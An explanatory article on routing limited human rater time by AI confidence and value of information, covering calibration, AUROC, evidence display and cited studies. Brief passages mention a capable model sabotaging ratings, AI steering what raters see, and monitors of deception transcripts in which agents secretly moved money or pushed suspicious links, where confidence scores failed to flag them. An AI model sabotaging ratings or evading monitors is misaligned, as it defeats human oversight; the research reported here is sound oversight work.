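# Allocating limited rater attention by AI confidence and value of information

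## What is allocated when rater time is short

A rater is a person who judges an AI system's output, for example by deciding whether an answer is helpful, whether a summary leaves something out, or whether a sentence is true. Developers use these judgments in training, to adjust a model towards the answers that raters preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method); in evaluation, to score a finished model; and in monitoring, to catch faults in a system already in use.

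Raters can read only a small fraction of the output. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. For each task, a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques candidate replies. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors earn over $50 an hour and are not expected to check facts beyond obvious mistakes.

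Closer checking takes far longer. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared pieces of finished work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. In other settings, the employer decides how long a task should take. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Some of them work to an estimated time per task, and more than half of that group felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in that finding and the sample is small, but the complaint is plausible.

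An obvious response to a shortage of rater time is to use an AI rater, a model that judges AI outputs itself. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that such models are fast and do not tire, but that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace people. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These rates are close, but agreement with experts who often disagree with each other is fairly weak evidence that the grader is right.

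*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep human raters even if the AI rater is cheap and nearly as good, or better: AI ability is uneven, people remain the source of information about human values, and a capable model might one day sabotage the ratings. A commenter on an earlier post by the same team disputed the second reason, arguing that an AI that predicts people well could predict a human committee's verdict without convening it. The case for people is simpler in fact-checking, because the AI rater makes some mistakes that a person would not.

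### Three decisions that share one budget

Anyone who runs a rating scheme has to decide which items a human sees, what material appears beside each item, and how much time or how many raters each item gets. These decisions all draw on the same rater hours, which is probably why people conflate them. A scheme can still get one right and another wrong, for instance by picking exactly the doubtful items and then showing raters misleading material. The sections below deal mainly with the first two decisions.

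Studies of how many ratings to collect per item appear to conflict. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models and found that, for a fixed total of ratings, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document on a full set gave more stable rankings than two ratings per document on half as many. That study had only three ratings per item to draw from, so it does not show what happens at 50 or 100.

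Much of the clash comes from differences in what the ratings are for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on a simulation by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology that tested thousands of ways to split a rating budget. Rating many items with a few raters each works best for checking a model against the majority verdict, while capturing how much people differ, for example on whether a joke is offensive, requires fewer items with many more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that the best number of raters rises when the analysis accounts for the same person judging many items, in one dataset from 40 per item to 100. Fact-checking is closer to the majority-verdict case, because a factual sentence usually has a right answer and extra raters mostly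 cancel out each other's mistakes.

### One sentence about algae

In experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters had to decide whether individual sentences were accurate. They give as representative a sentence from a chatbot's answer to a user who asked why some lakes are green. After attributing the color to algae and mentioning phosphorus and nitrogen, the answer continues, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters got through roughly 13 to 25 sentences an hour, so a sentence like this one takes about two to five minutes to rate.

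The AI rater in those experiments does the same job. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and reaches a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs that failed a format check (about 33 passed on average), and took the most common verdict as the AI's judgment. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely its judgment is to be right. If 33 runs pass and 20 of them call the algae sentence accurate, the confidence is 20/33, or about 0.61.

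The usefulness of such a number depends on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When it is perfect, 80% of judgments given 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right judgment has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI rater can have one property without the other. If it is right on 88% of sentences and reports 0.88 every time, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence cannot help anyone decide which sentences to check.

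Routing means deciding, for each item, whether a human judges it or the AI's judgment stands. Suppose the routing threshold is 0.62, so humans judge every item on which the AI's confidence is 0.62 or less. These items are called the low-confidence slice. The algae sentence, at 0.61, is one of them, so it goes to a rater. Hybridization is a broader term for combining human and AI judgments, which can also be done by averaging the two, but here it means routing by confidence.

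Once the sentence is on the rater's screen, an assistant can help. This is a model that gives the rater material such as quotations, reasoning or a verdict, and it may be the same model that acted as AI rater earlier. The material can include supporting evidence for the claim, such as a textbook passage on phosphorus and algal growth, and counter-evidence against it, such as a report of a lake where extra nitrogen changed nothing. With evidence-only assistance, the rater gets search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

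The value of a piece of information is how much it is expected to reduce the loss from a decision, so it depends on what the rater would have done without it. A rater who gardens and would have marked the sentence accurate anyway gains nothing from the textbook passage, even if it is true and relevant.

Raters can also over-rely on AI assistance, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, ignoring it when it is right. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the DeepMind work given before its results were out, explained how average accuracy can hide the damage. Assistance may raise accuracy overall while making raters less accurate than they would have been alone on the items where the model errs. The designers want complementarity, where the human and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

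A remaining problem is that an AI does the sorting. If the AI rater had passed a false sentence about algae with a confidence of 0.97, no human would have looked at it. If the assistant had found the report about nitrogen and left it out, the rater would not have known to look for it. Both are cases of steering, an AI's influence, intended or not, over which items or facts human raters attend to. The simplest protection against misplaced confidence is a random audit, in which humans review randomly chosen items regardless of the confidence the AI reports.

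### Why not show everything

Raters who are shown all the material every time may not be able to ignore the parts that don't help, so the choice of what to show them matters.

These raters have a few minutes per sentence, which limits how much they can read. In one condition, Jain and colleagues showed two complete AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Together they were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance. The raters' accuracy did not improve, and the researchers suspect that people stopped reading.

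A larger problem is that the material shown to raters can make their judgments worse. In the same experiments, raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the information might mislead. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion piece, describes a controlled study of crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks. Seeing the AI's suggestion did not make them faster, but it made them more confident and pulled their answers towards the suggestion. When the researchers later scored the same model against those human-approved labels, its results looked better than they should have. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the harm extends beyond individual labels to model evaluation, because a developer who uses labels that the model has influenced is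 partly measuring the model against itself.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, formalize the choice, for each case, between showing support information and withholding it under a budget. Their optimal policy withholds information wherever it would do more harm than good on average, even when the budget would cover showing it every time. In their tests on benchmark datasets, selective showing beat both never showing and always showing. However, a designer has to estimate where the information helps. The paper's proof limits the damage from bad estimates, but a policy built on them can still do worse than showing nothing.

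### Where the distinction comes from

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, described both approaches in a December 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. Rater assistance gives human raters an AI helper that can critique an output or do part of the checking. Hybridization combines judgments from human and AI raters who work separately, based on which is predicted to do better on a given item. The terms were not yet settled. In her talk that July, Bridgers had used "hybridizing" to mean choosing between kinds of assistance according to the model's confidence, rather than choosing which items go to which raters.

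The 2025 paper then tested assistance and hybridization together, and argues that they should be designed together because routing sends people the items on which the AI has low confidence. If the assistant is the same model, its reasoning is also most likely to be wrong on those items. Assistance that works well across all items may therefore fail on the ones people actually rate.

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a form of routing in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, known as selective prediction or rejection learning. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel instead trained a model to defer. Its training took into account how good the human decision-maker was on different cases, so it handed over the cases where that person would do better, not merely the ones where it was unsure. At each rate of deferral, it was more accurate than the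 rejection model. A plain confidence threshold is closer to rejection learning because it uses only the AI's confidence. It works to the extent that people happen to be better where the AI is weak.

The other precursor is active learning, in which developers choose the examples most worth labelling, often those the model is least confident about. A reader of the 2024 post pointed out that it didn't use the term, and an appendix to the 2025 paper discusses the connection. Both methods can use the same selection rule, but active learning is meant to improve a later model, while routing is meant to get the right verdict on the current item. An odd sentence may therefore need a human check even if a model would learn nothing from it.

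### Ten thousand sentences

The running example is a batch of 10,000 factual sentences written by a chatbot. An AI rater has judged all of them, and human raters have time to check about 1,500.

The proportions come from Jain and colleagues, whose test set held 1,918 sentences from real replies by Google's Gemini chatbot. Their AI rater matched the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers on 87.7% of the sentences. Its confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of them (14.6%), which would be about 1,460 in 10,000. The replies date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the AI rater was a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. A newer system would probably make fewer mistakes, but the same kind of allocation problem would remain.

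At 13 to 25 ratings an hour, one human rating for each of the 10,000 sentences would take 400 to 770 hours. One rating for each of the 1,500 would take 60 to 115 hours. Using a majority vote of five or six raters, as these researchers did, would take about 330 to 630 hours for the same 1,500.

The AI rater is 87.7% accurate, so it has misjudged about 1,230 of the 10,000 sentences, but nobody knows which ones. Human raters who reviewed 1,500 sentences at random would see about 185 of those mistakes. If they knew where the mistakes were, they could review all 1,230 and have time for 270 more sentences. A routing scheme is useful to the extent that it raises the number of mistakes reviewed from 185 towards 1,230, though raters must still judge those sentences correctly.

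## Working out where a rater's time is worth most

To compare ways of spending rater time, a designer has to estimate how much each would improve the final judgments. Decision theory has had a measure for this since the 1960s.

### Information that changes a decision

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the classic source on the value of information. A rater who thinks the algae sentence is 70% likely to be accurate will mark it accurate and expect to be wrong 30% of the time. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1, information that settled the question would be worth 0.30. A passage that could only move the rater's estimate to 60% or 90% would be worth nothing, since the verdict would stay the same.

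A perfectly rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information, because they give every source its proper weight. Real raters don't always do this, so Giacchetta and colleagues measure the value of information on actual human decisions, where it can be negative.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) also accounts for reading time in the measure. (The paper was written in 1995; 2013 is the date of the online copy.) Horvitz and Barry were designing screens for the engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If a fault appeared during an engine burn, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it, or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The existing screen crowded all the readings together.

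Their simpler measure, the expected value of revealed information, assumes an ideal reader. The computer has every reading and a model of how likely each fault is. It finds the best action given only what is already on screen, then the best action given one extra reading as well, and uses everything it knows to compare how good the two actions are. If the action stays the same, the extra reading is worth zero. A net version also counts the harm done by the delay while the engineer reads.

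This comparison can come out negative even for an ideal reader, because the computer has more evidence than it displays. Suppose all the available evidence makes the algae sentence 70% likely to be accurate, and the rater would mark it accurate unaided. A perfectly logical rater who then sees only the report of a lake where extra nitrogen changed nothing might lower their estimate to 40% and mark the sentence inaccurate. Judged on all the evidence, the chance of a right answer has fallen from 0.70 to 0.30, so showing that report alone has a value of −0.40. An assistant that selects evidence for raters can make their answers worse in the same way, even when the source it shows is genuine.

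Horvitz and Barry's other measure, the expected value of displayed information, replaces the ideal reader with a model of what an operator with a given level of training would probably do. Experienced trainers built these models by starting from the full diagnostic model and removing the distinctions that trainees tend to miss, which was laborious. Horvitz and Barry preferred the simpler measure, which assumes an ideal reader, for live monitoring, where only experts made the decisions. They thought the operator models would be more useful in training. They reported that staff were enthusiastic but reported no test of whether engineers made better decisions, so the paper is more useful for its definitions than as evidence.

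### The threshold rule

Giacchetta and colleagues avoid modelling how the person reasons. For an item x, they write r₀(x) for the expected loss when a rater decides without the extra information and r₁(x) for the expected loss when the rater has it. Both are averages over the pool of raters. The value of information is the difference:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, r₀ and r₁ are error rates. When 35% of raters get a sentence wrong unaided and 15% get it wrong after reading a quotation, the quotation is worth 0.20.

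Now suppose there is a budget B, the largest share of items on which raters can have the information. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy shows it wherever VoI(x) is at least

λ* = max(0, q₁₋B)

where q₁₋B is the cut-off that leaves a share B of the items above it. With a budget of 30%, that is the 70th percentile of VoI.

The proof starts from the fact that the total loss under any policy equals the loss with no evidence shown, minus the summed VoI of the items on which the policy shows evidence. Minimizing the loss therefore means collecting as much VoI as the budget allows. If a policy showed evidence on an item with a VoI of 0.05 and withheld it on one with a VoI of 0.10, swapping them would reduce the loss without showing evidence on any more items. The best policy therefore chooses items in descending order of VoI. It stops when VoI reaches zero, even if budget remains,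 because showing evidence on an item with negative VoI would increase the loss.

Suppose raters have time to read evidence on 450 of the 1,500 sentences that humans can check in the running example. If 700 sentences have a positive VoI, the threshold is the 450th-highest VoI. If only 300 do, the threshold is zero and the designer should leave the time for the other 150 checks unused.

The experiments in the paper count all mistakes equally and limit the number of items rather than the minutes. A rating scheme usually needs to allow for both stakes and time. Let s(x) be the cost of a mistake on item x, t(x) the minutes needed to read the evidence, and c the value of a rater's minute if spent elsewhere. The net value of showing the evidence is then

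s(x) · [r₀(x) − r₁(x)] − c · t(x)

When rater time is limited, the designer can rank items by value per minute and work down the list until time runs out. The value per minute at that point is c. This works well for thousands of small items, but with only a few large ones, the best combination may not follow the ranking exactly.

### Four sentences, room for two

The following invented example shows how far apart confidence and value can be. In each row, the error rates are those of human raters.

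| Sentence | AI confidence | Error without evidence | Error with evidence | Stakes | Value of showing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.40 |

The designer has room to show evidence on two sentences. Choosing the two with the lowest confidence gives A and C, for a total value of −0.08, which is worse than showing nothing. Choosing the two with the highest value gives D and B, for a total of 0.60. Two sentences picked at random would total 0.26 on average.

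Sentence A is hard for everyone, and the evidence barely helps. It might be a vague claim on which the sources disagree. Raters do fairly well on C until the assistant shows them something persuasive but wrong, such as an outdated page. D might give the dose of a medicine. The evidence prevents only two mistakes per hundred ratings, but each mistake is twenty times as serious. D would not have reached a human under the routing threshold of 0.62 from the running example.

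Even with room for all four sentences, the designer should leave the evidence off C. The total is then 0.62, compared with 0.52 for showing everything.

Reading time can change the order. If D's evidence is a leaflet that takes ten minutes to read and B's is a quotation that takes one, D yields 0.04 per minute and B yields 0.20, so B should come first.

### Estimating a difference nobody can observe

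The table gives two error rates for each sentence, but nobody can observe both on a single decision. A rater judges the algae sentence either with the textbook passage or without it. Showing the passage afterward and asking the same rater again doesn't solve the problem, because by then the rater has already thought about the sentence and committed to a verdict.

As in a drug trial, the solution is to show the evidence to some raters at random, withhold it from the others, and compare their error rates. If 35 of 100 raters misjudge sentence B without the evidence and 15 of another 100 misjudge it with the evidence, the estimated value of the evidence is 0.20. Giacchetta and colleagues treat the problem as causal inference, with the evidence as the treatment. Unusually, the treatment acts on the rater, while the outcome is whether the rater's verdict about something else is right.

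They list five assumptions under which the comparison recovers the true value:

- Nothing hidden influences both who gets the evidence and who makes mistakes. Letting raters open the evidence when they feel stuck would break this, because the evidence would then appear mostly beside sentences they were about to get wrong.
- Every kind of item has some chance of appearing with the evidence and some chance of appearing without it. A scheme that always shows evidence on low-confidence items can't reveal what raters would have done there unaided.
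- The recorded loss is the loss under the condition on record. If the log says a rater had the evidence but the page failed to load, the comparison is off.
- A rater's verdict depends only on the information shown for that item. Someone who reads about phosphorus beside one sentence and remembers it three sentences later breaks this assumption.
- The raters in both groups represent the pool that will do the work later.

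Randomly assigning both items and raters solves most of the problems on this list, but raters can still learn as they go. That seems the most likely problem in fact-checking, where one chatbot answer can yield several sentences on the same subject.

Sample size is a more practical obstacle. With 100 raters in each group, the estimate of 0.20 for sentence B has a 95% margin of about 0.12 either way. For sentence D, where the true difference is 0.02, about 1,600 raters per group would still leave an interval from roughly zero to 0.04. The stakes also multiply that uncertainty. If showing the evidence on D actually raised the error rate by one percentage point, it would be worth −0.20 instead of 0.40. Important items on which raters already do well are therefore the hardest to rank.

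No scheme can collect thousands of ratings for one sentence, so the estimates have to pool ratings from similar items. In one of the datasets used by Giacchetta and colleagues, 300 people each judged 20 emails from a set of 1,000, or about six judgments per email across both conditions. A model then learns to predict human error from the email's content.

Their preferred estimator splits the error rate by the true answer. For fact-checking, it estimates how likely the sentence is to be accurate, how often raters reject accurate sentences, and how often they pass inaccurate ones. Suppose showing raters counter-evidence raises wrongful rejections from 10% to 20% of accurate sentences but cuts wrongful passes from 70% to 30% of inaccurate ones. If a sentence is 90% likely to be accurate, the counter-evidence raises the error rate from 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.16 to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30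 = 0.21. If the sentence is only 50% likely to be accurate, the error rate falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Showing the counter-evidence reduces errors only when the sentence is less than 80% likely to be accurate.

AI confidence is useful here because a well-calibrated AI rater can supply the probability that the sentence is accurate. The other inputs describe how raters respond, so they have to come from data on raters.

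### What bad estimates can cost

Giacchetta and colleagues prove two limits on the damage from bad VoI estimates. Both depend on e, the root-mean-square error of those estimates, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake.

Compared with never showing the information, the policy can increase the average loss by at most

√B̂ · e − λ̂ · B̂

where B̂ is the share of items on which it actually shows the information and λ̂ is the threshold it uses. Suppose it does so on 30% of items with a typical error of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the limit is about 0.04, so the policy could cause up to four extra mistakes per hundred items. If the threshold is 0.20, the limit is about −0.005, which guarantees a small improvement. A high threshold leaves a safety margin, because the policy does harm on an item only if the estimate is too high by more than the threshold.

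Compared with the best possible policy, which shows the information on a share B* of the items, the extra loss is at most

√(B* + B̂) · e

With both shares at 30% and the same typical error, that is about 0.08. The true shortfall may be much smaller, because a wrong estimate matters only if it puts an item on the wrong side of the threshold. If an item's true value is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.50, both policies probably show the information.

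These limits show what makes a policy safe, but a designer can't look up the typical error they depend on. That error is the gap between the estimates and the true values, which nobody observes. At a plausible error of 0.10, the limits are also wider than most of the gains in the paper's tests.

### Emails and noisy images

In one test, people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, either alone or after seeing a machine-learning model's answer. Showing the model's answer every time lowered accuracy from about 0.79 to 0.76. The policy of Giacchetta and colleagues did best with a budget of 30%, reaching about 0.81. With larger budgets, it began to show answers where they did harm, and accuracy settled slightly below what people achieved alone. By then it was showing the answer on about 53% of emails, even when the budget allowed more.

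For comparison, the researchers tried a policy that showed the answer on the emails a classifier was least sure about. Its accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and never beat showing nothing. Uncertainty measures how hard an email is, and a wrong answer from the model may do the most harm on hard emails. The policy also had no way of deciding when to stop showing answers, because uncertainty is never negative. This test differs slightly from routing by an AI rater's own confidence, because the uncertainty came from a separate classifier rather than the model whose answers people saw.

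In the other test, people sorted 1,200 images with added noise into 16 categories, with help from a shortlist built to contain the right category about 95% of the time. Showing the list every time raised accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.85. The value-based policy did better than that at a budget of 70% and reached about 0.86 at 90%. The uncertainty-based policy matched the value-based one only at budgets of 80% or more, when most images got the list under either policy.

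The unassisted and assisted answers came from separate studies, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the two conditions. As a check, the researchers looked at trials where the shortlist contained all 16 categories and so didn't narrow the choice. Accuracy on those trials was 0.771, against 0.765 on the same images with no list. This suggests the two groups were comparable, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove it.

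The researchers also tried longer, more cautious shortlists. At the most cautious setting, 387 of the 1,200 lists contained every category. Showing the lists every time then added only about three points, and no policy clearly did better, since careful selection can't add much when the lists are uninformative.

The gain on emails is worth taking seriously, but it is small. Two percentage points is about four of the 200 emails in the test set. The reported intervals come from retraining the models five times on the same data split, so they do not reflect how the result might vary with a different set of test emails. The choice of estimator may not matter much. A simpler version, with one error model for each condition, did slightly better on emails at large budgets and on images at some small ones. However, an estimator that estimated positive value almost everywhere clearly hurt results on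 emails, because it lost the ability to withhold.

Both tests also used answers or shortlists from a model, whereas a fact-checker may see quotations and arguments. The method can only show or withhold all of this material together. To choose between a supporting passage and a counter-example, a designer would need separate estimates for each, and enough raters to make them. Replayed answers also don't establish how people behave under such a policy, and the researchers' user studies had mixed results.

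### Sending a person to one part of an item

A rater doesn't have to check a whole item. The algae sentence makes one claim about phosphorus and another about nitrogen, and a rater could check only the doubtful one. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. They had a cheap language model score every aspect, then looked for the few aspects that a human should also judge to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

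In their simplest model, the value of asking a human about an aspect is the product of two quantities:

- predictive relevance, the square of how strongly the human judgment affects the predicted score once the AI's scores are taken into account;
- residual uncertainty, the variance in the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict.

The average gap between AI and human scores can be a poor guide to where a human rating is most useful. If the AI always scores clarity 0.3 too high but ranks papers as humans do, subtracting 0.3 corrects its scores and a human rating adds nothing. If it gives nearly every paper 0.7 for evidence while human scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, a human rating is very informative, even if the average gap is smaller.

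Adding human ratings of three aspects to the AI's scores gave predictions about as good as human ratings of all ten aspects without the AI. For GPT-5-mini, the average error on the ten-point scale was 0.475 points with the three human ratings and the AI's scores, and 0.481 with the ten human ratings. The AI's scores alone gave an error of about 0.70. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement between AI and human did much worse, by 0.08 to 0.14 points when the rater could be asked about two aspects. Choosing by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 set-ups.

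When the winning rule could pick three aspects, it chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so it did no better than a fixed list of those three. Tan and colleagues also tried versions that adapted to the AI's scores on each paper, but these did slightly worse. A designer might therefore get most of the benefit by working out once which parts of an item need a human, without building a system that decides case by case.

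The results are probably optimistic, as the researchers say, because a language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and the scores in those same reviews made up the target. No reviewer answered questions about three aspects. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's judgments to predict the average score of the others, three aspects recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement available from adding all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when the judgments and scores came from the same reviews. They also make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper however many questions they answer.

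Their rule also never selected ethics for human review. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the human signal hardly varied, and the formula gives priority to aspects where that signal varies more. Tan and colleagues recommend that the people in charge always send such aspects to human review. In their data, this added one question and barely changed accuracy. The same problem would arise in fact-checking if one kind of error were rare but dangerous, unless the designer assigned that error high stakes from the start.

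### Predicting human error as well as the machine's

The same reasoning applies to choosing which items humans see at all. The value of a human check is the expected loss if the AI's judgment stands, minus the expected loss if a human decides. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) apply this to medical diagnosis in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They write g(x) for the algorithm's error on case x and f(x, k) for the human error after k units of effort, such as k doctors or k minutes. The aim is to minimize total error within the available effort by choosing which cases go to humans and how much effort each of those cases gets.

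The problem becomes manageable if every case sent to humans gets the same effort. The designer ranks cases by f − g, the human error minus the algorithm's error, and gives the algorithm the highest-scoring ones. The designer repeats this with different shares of cases going to the algorithm and keeps the best result. The ranking can change each time, because sending fewer cases to humans means more effort on each. In the running example, 1,500 ratings could cover 1,500 sentences once or 300 sentences five times. A sentence that one rater would probably get wrong may be worth sending to five raters.

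Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. The algorithm alone had a lower average error rate (about 4%) than the doctors (about 5.5%), but the best division of images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and a small number of images accounted for a disproportionate share of its errors. Leaving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors to give several opinions on each of the others.

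Raghu and colleagues also let the planner weight an algorithm's mistakes more heavily than a doctor's, by multiplying g(x) by a factor λ. Even a very large λ doesn't send every case back to the doctors, because the penalty is zero on cases where the algorithm makes no errors. Automating those cases still makes sense, but it is hard to know in advance which ones they are.

Ranking cases properly requires predicting both human error and the algorithm's error, and the researchers trained a separate model for each. Predicting human error takes repeated human judgments on items with known answers, which many rating schemes lack. The simplest substitute uses only the algorithm's output and ranks images by m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability of disease. This value is largest when m is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the doctors get the images on which the algorithm is least sure.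 This method improved on full automation, although the separate error models did better.

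## Choosing items by the AI's confidence

The AI rater's own confidence is the obvious signal for routing items when a designer lacks the data to predict human error, because it is available from the first day. Sending items below a confidence threshold to people helps only if people rate those items more accurately than the AI does. When the AI is more accurate overall, this usually requires its mistakes to be concentrated among those items.

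### Getting a number out of the model

Jain and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated runs, as with the algae sentence, where 20 of 33 valid runs gave the same verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one always has at least half the runs, so the scale goes from 0.5 to 1. The scale is also coarse. If one more of the 33 runs had agreed, the algae sentence would have moved from 0.61 to 0.64, past the threshold of 0.62 and out of the human queue. If the model has a 60% chance of calling a sentence accurate on any one run, the share of 33 runs that do so will usually be between 0.43 and 0.77. Many borderline items therefore land on one side of the threshold or the other by chance. More runs would reduce this effect but take more computing.

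Agreement also measures only how consistent the model is. If every run finds the same outdated web page, all 33 can return the same wrong verdict, which gives a confidence of 1.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and report a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. They took the most common answer and averaged the confidence across the runs that gave it. This average can differ widely from the agreement score. If 12 of 20 runs call the algae sentence accurate and report an average confidence of 0.90, the stated confidence is 0.90 and the agreement is 0.60.

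Free-text answers need an extra step, because "1969" and "in the summer of 1969" count as different strings. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 and Xu and colleagues adopted, first groups the answers by meaning. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter. Suppose 20 answers fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is about 0.80. The largest value that 20 answers could produce is ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing by it gives 0.27, and subtracting that from 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. A designer who divides by ln 3 instead, because there are three groups, gets 0.27 from the same answers. Raw scores like these are fine for ranking items, but nobody should read them as probabilities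 until they have been compared with actual results.

### Correcting the score on held-out data

To make that comparison, the designer sets aside some items with trusted answers and checks how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Isotonic regression then fits corrected scores to these results as closely as possible, with the single constraint that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score.

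Suppose the held-out set has 100 sentences at each of four raw scores:

| Raw score | Right out of 100 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 66 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 62 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 84 | 0.84 |

The AI did slightly worse at 0.80 than at 0.70, which breaks the rule, so the method pools the two groups and gives both their average of 0.64. A new sentence with a raw score of 0.80 then gets a confidence of 0.64.

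Xu and colleagues fitted their corrections on 634 items and tested them on 952 others. One of their measures was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of judgments with similar confidence. For GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, isotonic regression cut this error from 0.182 to 0.077, while Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, cut it to 0.048. The researchers still chose isotonic regression because it had the better (lower) Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right judgment, 0 for a wrong one). The two methods' scores were close, at 0.174 and 0.179, so the choice probably made little difference.

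Either correction leaves the items in the same order, apart from ties. If a single threshold on one AI's confidence decides which items go to people, they therefore get almost exactly the same items before and after the correction. Calibration becomes important when the designer uses the confidence value itself and not only the order, for example as the probability that a sentence is accurate in a value-of-information estimate, or to compare the AI's confidence with a rater's.

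### Calibrated, and no help in finding mistakes

The following invented example has 1,000 judgments, of which 800 are right, and three ways of scoring them. People have time to check 400.

| Score | What it reports | Calibration error | AUROC | Mistakes in the 400 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 for every item | 0 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Sharp | 0.95 for 600 items, 0.575 for 400 | 0 | 0.78 | 170 |
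| Boastful | 0.99 for the same 600, 0.90 for the same 400 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 170 |

The flat score gives every item the same confidence, so its 400 "lowest" items are a random draw and contain 80 of the 200 mistakes. The boastful score is badly calibrated, but its 400 lowest items contain 170 of the mistakes. This makes it the better score for choosing which items people see, and held-out data can be used to correct its numbers. No correction can make the flat score separate mistakes from correct answers.

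Xu and colleagues found a real case much like the flat score. Part of their test used 306 transcripts from experiments on AI deception, in which an assistant might push a user towards a suspicious link or secretly move money while doing office work. GPT-5-mini had to decide whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious, and was right 76.8% of the time. They tried 39 ways of scoring its confidence, and all of them had an AUROC close to 0.50. The best reached 0.523 after isotonic regression, with a respectable calibration error of 0.053. Its Brier score was 0.180, slightly worse than the 0.178 it would have got by reporting 0.768 for every transcript.

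This result is worrying for anyone who wants to use confidence to monitor AI systems, though the labels may explain part of it. In SHADE-Arena, the source of 106 of the transcripts, an AI agent had a harmful side task, and the researchers labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed it. An agent that tried and failed could be labelled "not deceptive". GPT-5-mini would then be marked wrong for correctly finding the attempt suspicious, and such mislabelled items pull AUROC towards 0.5. The researchers describe the model as confidently wrong on SHADE-Arena in one place and underconfident in another, so the cause is not settled.

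The same kinds of score did much better on a different set of 191 questions, chosen because the model's confidence was low. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with roughly 0.69 to 0.73 for agreement and entropy, which is some evidence for simply asking the model how confident it is. But the questions came from eight sources, and the model's accuracy ranged from zero on the hardest source to over 80% on the easiest. A score can do well on such a mixture just by separating hard sources from easy ones, so a designer whose items are all of one kind should measure AUROC on that kind alone.

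### Signals from outside the AI's confidence

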